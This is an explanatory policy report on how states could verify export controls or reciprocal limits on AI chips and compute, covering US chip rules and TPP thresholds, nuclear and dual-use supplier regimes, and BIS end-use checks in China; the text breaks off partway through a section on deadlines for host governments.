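# Verifying export controls on AI chips and compute between states that distrust each other

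## What is restricted and what has to be verified

Export controls on AI chips are laws that restrict who abroad can obtain the processors used to train and run AI systems. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022. Some people go further and propose that rival states agree to limit their computing capacity, each on condition that the other does the same. To check compliance with either kind of restriction, a state has to find out where the chips are and who is using them, but much of the evidence is in a country whose government it distrusts.

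### Chips, compute and licences

An AI chip is built to multiply and add large tables of numbers very fast. These operations make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, calls the chips AI accelerators. The best known are Nvidia's H100, the upgraded H200 and the newer Blackwell generation; Huawei's Ascend is the leading Chinese line. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia, and a server typically holds four or eight of them. Developers wire thousands of servers together in a data centre. In June 2025 the AI company xAI had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips in its Colossus cluster, according to the think-tank report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (IFP, 2025).

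Compute is the processing capacity that such machines supply, and its user need not own them. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that firms can build leading AI systems on rented clusters without ever importing a chip. This complicates any check, because a chip has an owner and a physical location, but rented compute reaches its user over a network, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

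AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* gives the European Union's definition, which includes software and technology as well as physical items. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* lists terrorism and weapons of mass destruction among the uses that make a civilian item a concern. A hospital and an army can use the same chip, and no one can tell from the chip which of them has it. Governments therefore tend to license dual-use goods case by case and refuse outright only for particular destinations and buyers.

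Whether a US exporter needs a licence, which is the government's permission to export, depends on where the item falls on a control list, the destination country, the end user and the end use. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. This may be the purchaser, but is never the forwarding agent who carries the goods part of the way. End use is the purpose the goods serve, which on paper is a statement of intention. The export-control glossary of the University of Arkansas at Little Rock describes it as how the recipient "intends to use" the goods. Officials can check a crate against its invoice on the day it ships, but they can only check the stated end use later, by looking at what the recipient did with the goods.

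US controls still apply after the first delivery. If an American firm ships servers to a data centre in Malaysia, and the data centre sells them to a buyer in another foreign country, that sale is a re-export. A sale to another company in Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Either may need its own US licence, and under BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015), a US-origin item stays subject to US rules however many times it changes hands. The same rules cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters for AI chips because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's. US jurisdiction therefore extends along a chain of owners that US officials mostly cannot see. They fear diversion, in which a controlled good passes to a user, place or purpose that its licence does not allow.

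### How US rules measure a chip

To say which chips need a licence, a government needs a measure of speed that works across designs. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). The 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length puts 8-bit and 16-bit work on a common scale. For example, 600 trillion operations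 per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. BIS adds up the values for all the processing units on the chip and uses the highest total if different bit lengths give different results.

For the H100, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with an asterisk. The asterisk matters. Nvidia's datasheet explains that the figure assumes sparsity, a technique that saves work when many of the numbers are zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity. That leaves 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, and so

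TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

The 16-bit figures lead to the same result, since the H100 runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

A data-centre chip falls into the strictest US category if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. It also falls into that category if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could install in large numbers. A less strict category starts at a TPP of 2,400 for some chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip for China, to fit under the thresholds. IFP puts its 8-bit speed at 296 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400.

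TPP also lets analysts add up the compute of different chips. They often state the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. By IFP's figures, a Blackwell chip of the type in Colossus supplies about two and a half times the compute of an H100, so the whole cluster came to roughly 276,000 H100-equivalents.

TPP has limitations that would matter to two states bargaining over a cap. It leaves out memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it moves data to and from memory about 40 per cent faster, and IFP cites an Nvidia claim that it can run large language models up to twice as fast. TPP also applies no discount to arithmetic on very short numbers. The fastest Blackwell chip in IFP's comparison has a TPP of 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, so it counts as 2.5 or 3.8 H100s depending on the format. In December 2025, IFP found that no AI company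 was yet getting the full benefit of 4-bit arithmetic in training. Under a cap, a state with many Blackwell chips would want each one counted as 2.5 H100s.

The speed of a chip model is relatively easy to check, because the manufacturer publishes it and a laboratory can test a sample. It is much harder to establish how many chips a country holds, where they are and who is using them. Which of these facts a verifier needs depends on the kind of restriction.

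### Three arrangements that people confuse

The US chip controls on China are a policy of denial, in which one state keeps goods from a rival. China never agreed to them, so when a Chinese company obtains forbidden H100s, somebody may have broken US law, but China has broken no promise and has no obligation to help the US find out. BIS and the exporters do the checking, and US law requires the exporters to make the first inquiries about their customers. They must check people including resellers, shippers and end users, many of whom are outside China. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), even before the latest rule exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to sell them anywhere to companies with headquarters in China.

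Cheating on a policy of denial means diverting chips, which happens on a commercial scale. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the 2022 to 2024 controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions press investigations of smuggling in which single bulk orders exceeded $100 million. With legal sales into China, the difficulty is verifying end use, which Tang and Tran call structurally very hard because a buyer can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide the real beneficiary, and Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military industry.

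States that make the same sensitive goods sometimes jointly withhold them from third parties through supplier regimes. Members agree on a list of goods, and each then controls them under its own law. The Australia Group lists items of use in chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime does the same for missiles and other means of delivery, as Global Sanctions' *Export controls* summarises. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, its members changed their common list at a meeting in December 2015, and BIS then revised the American list to match.

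Verification of export controls is national, meaning that each government checks its own exporters and there is no international inspectorate. A company may cheat its own government as well as other states by shipping without a licence, or the government itself may appro, or quietly tolerate, a sale that its partners have turned down. Cheating by a government is harder to prove, because the government can always say that it checked the buyer and found nothing wrong.

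States can also withhold technology jointly to deny it to a rival. After American diplomacy, the Netherlands agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of some advanced chipmaking machines, and CSIS reports that Japan has also aligned its rules. The effect on China is much like that of an American ban, but Washington also has to verify whether its allies enforce what they have agreed.

Reciprocal restriction differs from both because the rivals themselves accept the limit. Each might cap its own compute, or the two might agree on how much each may obtain from the other. The states are then the suspected violators, so each has to check the other's compliance through its own intelligence, inspections or a third party that both accept. A government could cheat by keeping undeclared chips, running more compute than it had agreed to, or letting its companies do so.

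Export records would be a poor guide to such cheating, because a state can build compute without importing it. The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon will take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The United States could learn little about that share of the market from its licensing files. China would be no better informed about the Nvidia chips in American data centres, because its officials do not license them.

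The September 2026 summit produced a dialogue on AI risks but no announced limit on compute. The closest existing example of mutual restraint is the October 2025 trade truce, in which the United States and China paused an escalation of tariffs and export controls. Because the truce concerns policy, each side can largely check compliance by reading the other's published rules. Those rules would not be enough to verify a limit on compute, which would apply to what happens inside buildings.

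### Evidence, judgement and action

People often use "verification" for three activities that are better kept separate. Monitoring is gathering evidence, verification in the strict sense is judging from that evidence whether a party has complied, and enforcement is acting on that judgement.

If a chip licensed for use in only one data centre stops responding to location requests, the owner may have smuggled it abroad, or a technician may have unplugged it. The missing response alone doesn't show which, so somebody has to decide which explanation is more likely and how sure to be before acting. More sensitive monitoring usually catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, where the owner has complied, so better equipment does not remove the need for judgement.

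Under a policy of denial, one government can collect the evidence, reach a finding and enforce it. BIS, for example, can impose civil penalties or cut a foreign company off from American exports. If BIS gets the facts wrong, an innocent company suffers, but the company can argue its case. Two rival states may have no court or higher authority to settle their dispute. The injured side can protest, retaliate or abandon its own limit, and any of these may lead the other side to do the same. A false alarm that would block one trader's shipment under denial could end an agreement between two states. Reciprocal restriction therefore requires better evidence than denial does, and the party that holds the evidence has stronger reasons to conceal it.

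### The US controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The test for chips combined processing performance with the speed of the connections between chips, and Nvidia soon offered China versions with slower connections. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the test by dropping connection speed and adding performance density. BIS also extended licensing to about 40 more countries. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and put 140 more companies on its Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence. The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance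 Guidance* reports that the Trump administration declined in May to enforce it. During 2025 the new administration banned sales of the H20 to China, then approved limited quantities, and refused to allow sales of a Blackwell chip there. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it extended the controls to compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

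China has meanwhile restricted exports of critical minerals and discouraged purchases of American chips. It barred imports of the H20 in 2025, as IFP notes, and capped purchases of the H200 in 2026, according to The Korea Times.

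## How supplier regimes include rival states without inspecting them

The United States and China restrict chip and mineral exports to each other, but they have agreed to follow the same rules on nuclear exports. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which has 48 member governments, including Russia. The group has no inspectors, and members learn about an export refusal mainly from the government that made it. The United States and the Soviet Union began working this way in 1975, so half a century of evidence shows how rivals cooperate under national verification.

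### From a common list to a single licence

Frequency inverters, which control the speed of electric motors, illustrate the procedure. Lifts contain them, and a few high-frequency models can also drive the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium, as Stewart explains in *Finally a functional regime* (2025), a history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) drawn from British archives.

The members begin by agreeing on what to control. The NSG keeps a "trigger list" of items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactor vessels. Exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards, meaning inspections in the buyer's country by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An older body, the Zangger Committee, made the first such list. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) traces the committee to fifteen states that met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under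 the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle which equipment the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliged them to control. An inverter is not made specially for nuclear use, so it falls under a separate list of dual-use goods that the NSG adopted in 1992.

Any member can stop a change to these lists. Under the NSG's rules for nuclear exports, "Unanimous consent is required for any changes in these Guidelines" (IAEA, *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea*, 2016). The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), likewise requires consensus for every decision, including the admission of new members. The rule caused trouble at the first plenary meeting, which broke off in April 1996 because the founders could not agree on everything and did not finish until July, according to the Arrangement's own history.

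An agreed list has no legal force in a member state until that state writes it into its own law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes how the United States divides export controls among three agencies: the Commission handles nuclear equipment and material, the Energy Department handles nuclear technology and assistance, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that some members took as long as a year to enact a change. During that time, an inverter could need a licence in one member state but not in another.

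The manufacturer then applies to its own government. Under the *Initial Elements*, the decision to allow or refuse a transfer "will be the sole responsibility of each Participating State". The NSG likewise says, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), that it "does not take collective decisions on licence applications". Its members have agreed only on what a licensing officer should obtain and consider. Under the dual-use guidelines, in the IAEA's companion *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), the officer should get a statement from the end user of what the goods are for and where they will be, along with an assurance that they will not be used for a nuclear explosive. The officer should also ask whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer, a test that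 a lift company ordering centrifuge-grade inverters ought to fail.

If the government refuses, it notifies the other members so that the buyer cannot simply try the next supplier. Wassenaar members report refusals for ordinary dual-use goods as totals, twice a year. For goods on a shorter list of sensitive items, they report each refusal separately within 60 days and name the consignee, the end user, the stated use and the reason for refusing. These reports cover only sales to non-members, so the regime gives its members little information about each other's purchases.

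The regimes differ most over what happens when a buyer refused by one member turns to another. NSG members agreed in 1992 not to approve a dual-use sale that another member had refused "without first consulting with the State that issued the notification". In its report on 1999, BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, described this as a "no undercut" policy, under which members should honour each other's refusals and must take any disagreement to the government that refused. The published dual-use guidelines contain no such clause. Stewart found that the members put the notification procedure into a separate memorandum of understanding.

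Wassenaar's rule is looser than the NSG's. Under the *Initial Elements*, as amended up to 2002, a refusal "will not impose an obligation on other Participating States to deny similar transfers". A member that approves what another has refused in the past three years need only tell the rest, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. This duty covers only sensitive items and an "essentially identical transaction". The government that first refused the sale may therefore hear of it only when the inverters are already running, whereas in the NSG it can argue against the sale before they ship. Neither rule gives it a veto, because an NSG member still decides for itself after the consultation.

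Members also pool what they know about suspicious buyers. The NSG holds an annual information exchange meeting, with a session for licensing and enforcement officials, and a US agency runs the computer system members use to share information. Russia and China can take part because they choose what to submit. No member may visit another's licensing office or audit its files.

### Why rivals joined

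India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, decided to bring the main nuclear exporters together, starting with Moscow and Paris. His advisers took Soviet participation for granted, according to US records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, but it had co-sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States and had followed the treaty's norms in its nuclear dealings. The Soviets had agreed to attend a meeting by December 1974, while France, an American ally, did not agree until the following April.

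Shared fear of third parties explains the Soviet decision well. Neither superpower wanted more nuclear states, and each could expect the other to be sincere about this even if they distrusted each other over missiles. Moscow could also present the group at home as part of better relations with the West. According to a British embassy note from 1976, summarised in *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), the Soviet news agency TASS set non-proliferation efforts against the enemies of détente. In 1977, when the United States and France were ready to let the meetings lapse, the Soviet Union was among the states that pressed for more meetings, according to Stewart.

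But fear of a third party did not make the rivals confide in each other. By 1976 Britain had information that Pakistan might be buying inverters for centrifuges. British officials approached the other manufacturing countries one at a time rather than raising the matter with the NSG, partly because France preferred informal contacts and partly because they worried that the Soviets would exploit the affair to draw Pakistan closer. Similarly, the United States hesitated to invite Brazil into the group because it did not want to expose its talks with Brazil to the Soviet Union. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, but after September 1977 the NSG held no full meeting until March 1991. Only the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the group and led it to adopt a list of dual-use goods.

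Commercial assurance mattered more to the Western members. A US government paper of March 1974 warned that suppliers might ignore the Zangger Committee's list if they expected France, which had not joined, to sell the same goods without safeguards. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join the new group unless France did. France was willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier gained a commercial advantage by relaxing them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) raised the same concern when it adopted the dual-use list, stating that its members recognised a need to ensure that "commercial competition does not compromise their mutually shared non-proliferation objectives". This sort of assurance can work without inspectors to some extent, because a company that loses an order after its government refuses a licence has a strong reason to find out who filled it and to complain. It fits the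 Soviet case less well, since the Soviet Union had few nuclear sales to lose in 1975.

China's dealings with the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are the best evidence that states will also accept export rules in return for access to technology. The United States and its six main economic partners founded the regime in 1987. Its strictest rules cover missile systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China, which was not a member, sold missiles, and in 1991 the United States responded with sanctions that held up exports of satellites and fast computers. China promised in 1992 to observe the guidelines, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

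A dispute followed over Chinese M-11 missiles for Pakistan, and the United States imposed new sanctions in 1993. The dispute was partly technical. A missile that carries a heavy warhead less than 300 kilometres may fly further with a lighter one, so the seller and its critic can classify the same missile differently. In 1994 China agreed that the limit applied to any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of the range and payload, and the United States again lifted its sanctions. China's commitment was still narrower than a member's. GAO noted in 2002 that it covered the original 1987 guidelines and parameters but not what members had added since.

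Russia also had to make a concession to join Wassenaar, the successor to a regime that had targeted Moscow. In 1995, before the founders admitted it, Russia promised the United States that it would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish the existing ones by the end of 1999. It withdrew the promise in 2000 but remained a member. Once a state has joined, the other members cannot easily use admission as leverage.

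All these bargains depended on asking little of members. France told the United States that it would accept no institutions to formalise an agreement. Kissinger assured the French foreign minister that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect existing contracts and that its meetings would be informal and confidential. French officials predicted that the result would be the lowest common denominator, and an American official replied that this was the nature of such activities. The resulting rules were weak. France would not require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, so the first guidelines required them only for the exported items and what came from them. The group did not adopt the full requirement until 1992, the year France joined the NPT.

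States had little to lose by joining a supplier regime. That explains why states with quite different motives could join the same one, and probably why rivals tolerated each other as members, though it does not explain why anyone wanted a regime. A Soviet violation would have helped some third country towards a nuclear bomb, which would have been bad for the United States but would not have altered the balance between the two arsenals. Washington could therefore accept a degree of uncertainty about Soviet export licensing that it could not have accepted about the number of Soviet missiles.

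### The veto in CoCom

Early in the Cold War, the Western allies had built a regime that targeted the rival instead of including it. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, consisted of the United States and its allies, including Japan, and aimed to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Each member could veto the others' exports of listed goods, and members used certificates of delivery to help confirm that shipments had arrived. In 1975, French officials said that the nuclear group must not become a body like CoCom.

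CoCom, which dissolved in 1994, let any member veto another's sale. Its members could accept this because they were allies who shared an adversary and depended on one another for defence. Wassenaar, which succeeded it in 1996, includes Russia. Any member can block a new restriction, but none can stop another's sale. Russia would hardly have joined a body that let the United States veto its exports, and the United States would not have given Russia a veto over American ones.

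### Open breaches and missing reports

The regimes have had successes. According to GAO, State Department officials believed the MTCR had helped end ballistic missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan, although GAO cautioned that governments had used other tools at the same time. The regimes' failures are more informative about rivals, because the members at fault were major powers.

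In 2001 Russia supplied fuel for India's reactors at Tarapur. Under a 1992 rule of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), members could not make such sales to India because it did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The rule had an exception for transfers "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities". Russia said the sale qualified, and the United States disagreed. GAO, the US congressional audit agency, called the export a "clear violation" of Russia's commitments and found that the NSG had no direct means of preventing it. Russia remained a member. In 2008 the NSG's members agreed by consensus to allow nuclear trade with India's safeguarded civilian facilities, so sales to those plants no longer needed the safety exception.

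China relied on a different exception. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it was already helping Pakistan with nuclear power at Chashma. Pakistan, too, rejected safeguards on all its facilities, but the guidelines apply that requirement to a new member only for agreements it makes after joining. When China later undertook to build a third and a fourth reactor at the site, it claimed that an earlier agreement covered them. The United States disagreed. No NSG body had the authority to settle the question, and China built the reactors.

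In both cases, the other members knew about the sales, because a power reactor is hard to hide and the sellers defended their sales in public. Inspectors would have added little. The members lacked an agreed way to decide whether an exception applied and a means of acting on the decision. A chip regime would have the same problems, and it would also have trouble getting evidence, because AI chips are small and numerous enough to cross borders unnoticed.

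Reporting between members has also been poor, and not only among rivals. GAO found that the United States reported none of the 27 refusals it should have reported to the Australia Group between 1996 and 2001. About half of Wassenaar's members reported their refusals late. GAO also recorded the US government's view that Russia was among at least three countries without effective export controls when they joined certain regimes. A government that reports no refusals may have received no suspicious applications, failed to spot them, or chosen not to report its refusals. Only an outsider with access to its files could tell which, and the regimes don't provide that access.

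### Russia, Wassenaar and the chip lists

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most other members of Wassenaar have tried to keep advanced technology from Russia, which is also a member. Because Wassenaar decides by consensus, Russia has a say in what the common list contains. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) recounts that in January 2024 the European Commission cited reports of Russia blocking controls on emerging technologies within Wassenaar. Such blocking mattered particularly to the European Union, because EU law lets the Commission add goods to the EU list only where the member states have accepted an international commitment to control them.

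EU member states have stayed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but in May 2025 they confirmed commitments they had accepted outside its consensus decisions. The Commission used these to create a new series of EU-only entries in the EU control list. One entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, including the H100. A further update, in force since 20 November 2026, adds data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. The 1,600 and 5.92 thresholds match the density test in the strictest US category, so EU and US thresholds are partly identical without a Wassenaar decision. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines also rest on national decisions rather than Wassenaar ones. EU sanctions on Russia refer to the EU control list, so every chip the EU adds to it is also banned from export to Russia, which is itself a Wassenaar member.

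Controls that governments coordinate outside the regime bind only the governments that adopt them, and each may set its own threshold. This creates gaps of the kind Wassenaar was meant to prevent. For example, a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a low density is in the strictest American category but outside the new European entries.

The regime still reaches some decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the 2026 update also reflects decisions that Wassenaar, the NSG and the Australia Group took in 2025. According to the National Law Review, many of the changes from the regimes relaxed old thresholds. The general limit for one class of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and batteries now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram instead of 350. Its examples of tighter regime controls, on DNA synthesisers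 and a chemical-weapons precursor, come from the Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong. These examples are what one would expect if a rival member lets the others loosen controls but resists new ones that could be used against it, though they are too few to prove it.

China has never been a member of Wassenaar, so it cannot block a chip entry on the control list and has no obligation to comply with one. Admitting China would not obviously help, because the states that want chip controls want them mainly against China. It would become a second member with a strong reason to refuse consent.

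### The complaint about exclusive clubs

China objects that the regimes are exclusive clubs in which a few technologically advanced states write rules for everyone else and use security as a reason to hold back developing countries. In 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

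The Nuclear Suppliers Group has been suspected of being a cartel since it began. French diplomats worried in 1975 about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and the group published its guidelines in 1978 partly to dispel talk of a secret one. When the members prepared to meet again in 1991, a Russian representative suggested to Britain that the group should include major customers such as India, although Moscow did not insist on it. The members preferred to control who joined, and *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023), a summary of British government papers, describes a draft memorandum under which participating governments could exclude undesirable ones.

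In the account the IAEA published in May 2026, the NSG's members acknowledge these concerns but reject the charge behind them. They say they have always aimed to meet their obligations as suppliers and to make peaceful nuclear trade easier. They add that confidential meetings allow frank discussion and that the group publishes the resulting rules. They also point out that few NPT parties have ever been refused a listed item and that the group remains open to further supplier countries. This answers the accusation about motives better than the one about representation. A state outside the group may declare that it follows the guidelines, but this gives it "no rights or privileges" and no vote on future changes.

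China's conduct somewhat weakens its case against supplier regimes. It has belonged to the NSG since 2004, and since 2016 it has used the consensus rule to hold up India's admission. Its objection seems strongest against the regimes it has not been able to join. Still, the complaint matters for chip controls, because a government that regards a control list as an instrument of its rivals has little reason to enforce it at home, and national verification depends entirely on that enforcement.

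### Limits on sales and limits on oneself

The nuclear powers never let the Nuclear Suppliers Group restrict their own arsenals. The guidelines of the 1970s applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons. One of Britain's stated aims for the negotiations of August and September 1975 was that the rules should not affect its status as a nuclear-weapon state. In the early 1990s, its defence ministry raised a similar concern that members might apply the new dual-use controls to sales to nuclear-weapon states, making it harder to buy parts for the British weapons programme. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what India or Pakistan should be unable to buy, but did not subject their own stockpiles to the rules.

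Rivals can therefore jointly restrict their sales to others, even when each checks only itself and sometimes cheats. The United States and China might do the same with AI chips if they came to fear the same buyers, such as terrorist groups or a third state with a dangerous programme. Each would license its own exporters and tell the other which sales it had refused. A reciprocal limit on their own compute would require independent checks on the members themselves, which the supplier regimes have never provided. Without such checks, the state suspected of cheating would be the one checking for it, and an undetected violation would directly strengthen the other side's main competitor.

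## How a government checks its exports before and after shipment

A government verifies an export mostly through paperwork before the goods leave and occasional visits after they arrive. It has strong leverage before shipment because it can withhold the licence until it gets the information it wants. After shipment, it depends on the buyer for access, and in China on the buyer's government as well.

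### From application to delivery

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers holding 1,000 H200 chips to a data centre in Shanghai. It applies to BIS for a licence, naming the chips, the buyer and the intended use. Officials from several US departments review the application. Because the sale is worth more than $50,000, the exporter also needs an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) set that threshold for most exports to China that require a licence. The ministry therefore makes a written statement about the buyer before anything ships, which is meant to make a later American visit easier to arrange.

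The Cold War regime CoCom established the practice of having the buyer's government vouch for a sale. An importer in one member country obtained an import certificate from its own government, which recorded the importer's promise to bring the goods into the country and not to send them elsewhere without permission. The exporter attached the certificate to its licence application. After the goods cleared customs, the importing government issued a delivery verification, which allowed the exporter's government to close its file. The system confirmed only that the goods had arrived, and it relied on the importing government's honesty.

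If American officials doubt that the Shanghai company is a real data-centre business, they can ask for a pre-licence check, a visit to the buyer before they decide on the licence. BIS may then approve the sale with conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a review of sales of chipmaking equipment to China, gives examples such as a restriction to civilian use. The American exporter holds the licence, so it has to tell the Chinese buyer the conditions. If the buyer ignores them, the exporter is also the party BIS can most easily punish.

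When the servers leave, the exporter files an electronic export record and keeps the invoice and the air waybill. These documents show what the exporter declared and where the carrier was supposed to deliver the servers. They can be accurate even if someone moves the servers to another building a month later.

### The visit after shipment

A post-shipment verification is a visit to check on delivered goods. BIS uses the term "end-use checks" for both these visits and pre-licence checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how they work. Specialists at BIS search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions. They notify the foreign government or the company, and an official arranges the visit with the US embassy. Usually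 an export control officer, a BIS official stationed abroad, goes to the site and collects evidence. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

GAO found that under BIS's guidelines, the visiting official was supposed to inspect the goods, or the records of what had happened to them, and confirm that they were at the right facility and were being used for the stated purpose. In Shanghai, the official could count the servers and compare serial numbers with the invoice, but would learn much less about how the servers were used.

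BIS rates a check favourable if the official found the buyer in compliance, unfavourable if there were signs of a breach, and "unverified" if the official could not complete the check. A check may be unverified because the company refused to cooperate, because it was not at its address, or because its government never scheduled the visit, even though the company would have cooperated. In the fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS carried out 676 checks that mainly concerned possible diversion to Russia or Belarus. It rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so unverified ratings outnumbered unfavourable ones by more than two to one.

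After an unfavourable check, the specialist is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead, which may end in a fine or a prosecution. After an unverified one, the company should also go on the watch list, and BIS may add it to the public Unverified List. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, and they must obtain a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. The company can still buy American goods, though with more paperwork and under more suspicion, whereas the Entity List imposes licence requirements that often amount to a ban. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* notes that a failed check also hurts the American exporter, which may lose its ability to ship to that customer.

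### China's consent

American officials began end-use checks in China after President Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998. The Bureau of Export Administration later presented the hundredth check as a sign of good cooperation, but China limited the number and scope of the visits.

In April 2004 the US and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on an End-Use Visit Understanding. Its text is classified, but the public summary in *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), a fact sheet on that month's trade talks, mentions procedures for the visits and a way to consult about problems. It also expresses the hope that the understanding would allow more high-technology exports to China, which is probably why China agreed. Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, said in a speech that October, reproduced in USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), that only countries that gave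 American officials access could expect more flexible licensing. He told reporters that visits in China were now on schedule, met no resistance, and had found no diversion.

The arrangement later worked less smoothly. In April 2006 the ministries still called "full implementation" of the understanding essential (BIS 2006), which suggests that they had not achieved it. GAO counted 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials that the Commerce Department approved for China between 2002 and 2007, and 903 of them required a post-shipment visit. GAO said that visits remained limited but could not publish how many had taken place, because the department argued that the number would help violators. Outsiders therefore could not tell how often officials had made the required visits.

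A dispute over a US programme for trusted customers showed more clearly that inspections in China needed Chinese consent. In 2007 BIS began to let selected Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licences. In return, the companies accepted reviews of their records and possible visits by US officials, but BIS had not settled the terms of those visits with China. That October MOFCOM announced that Chinese organisations could not host foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission, so the companies could no longer admit US inspectors on their own. BIS asked to visit one of them under the 2004 understanding, and the two ministries agreed to postpone the visit while they negotiated. GAO recommended suspending the programme until they had an agreement. The Commerce Department disagreed, saying the 2004 understanding already covered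 every such inspection.

### Deadlines for host governments

Fifteen years later, Americans were still complaining about access. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had routinely restricted the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

On 7 October 2022, the day it announced its first controls on AI chips, BIS also set deadlines for end-use checks. JD Supra's *New BIS Policy Cracks Down* describes two 60-day periods. If officials cannot carry out a check within 60 days of requesting it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government's lack of cooperation prevented the check and another 60 days pass without one, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers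 Unverified and Entity Lists* reports that the second period began immediately for companies already on the Unverified List, so it ended in early December.

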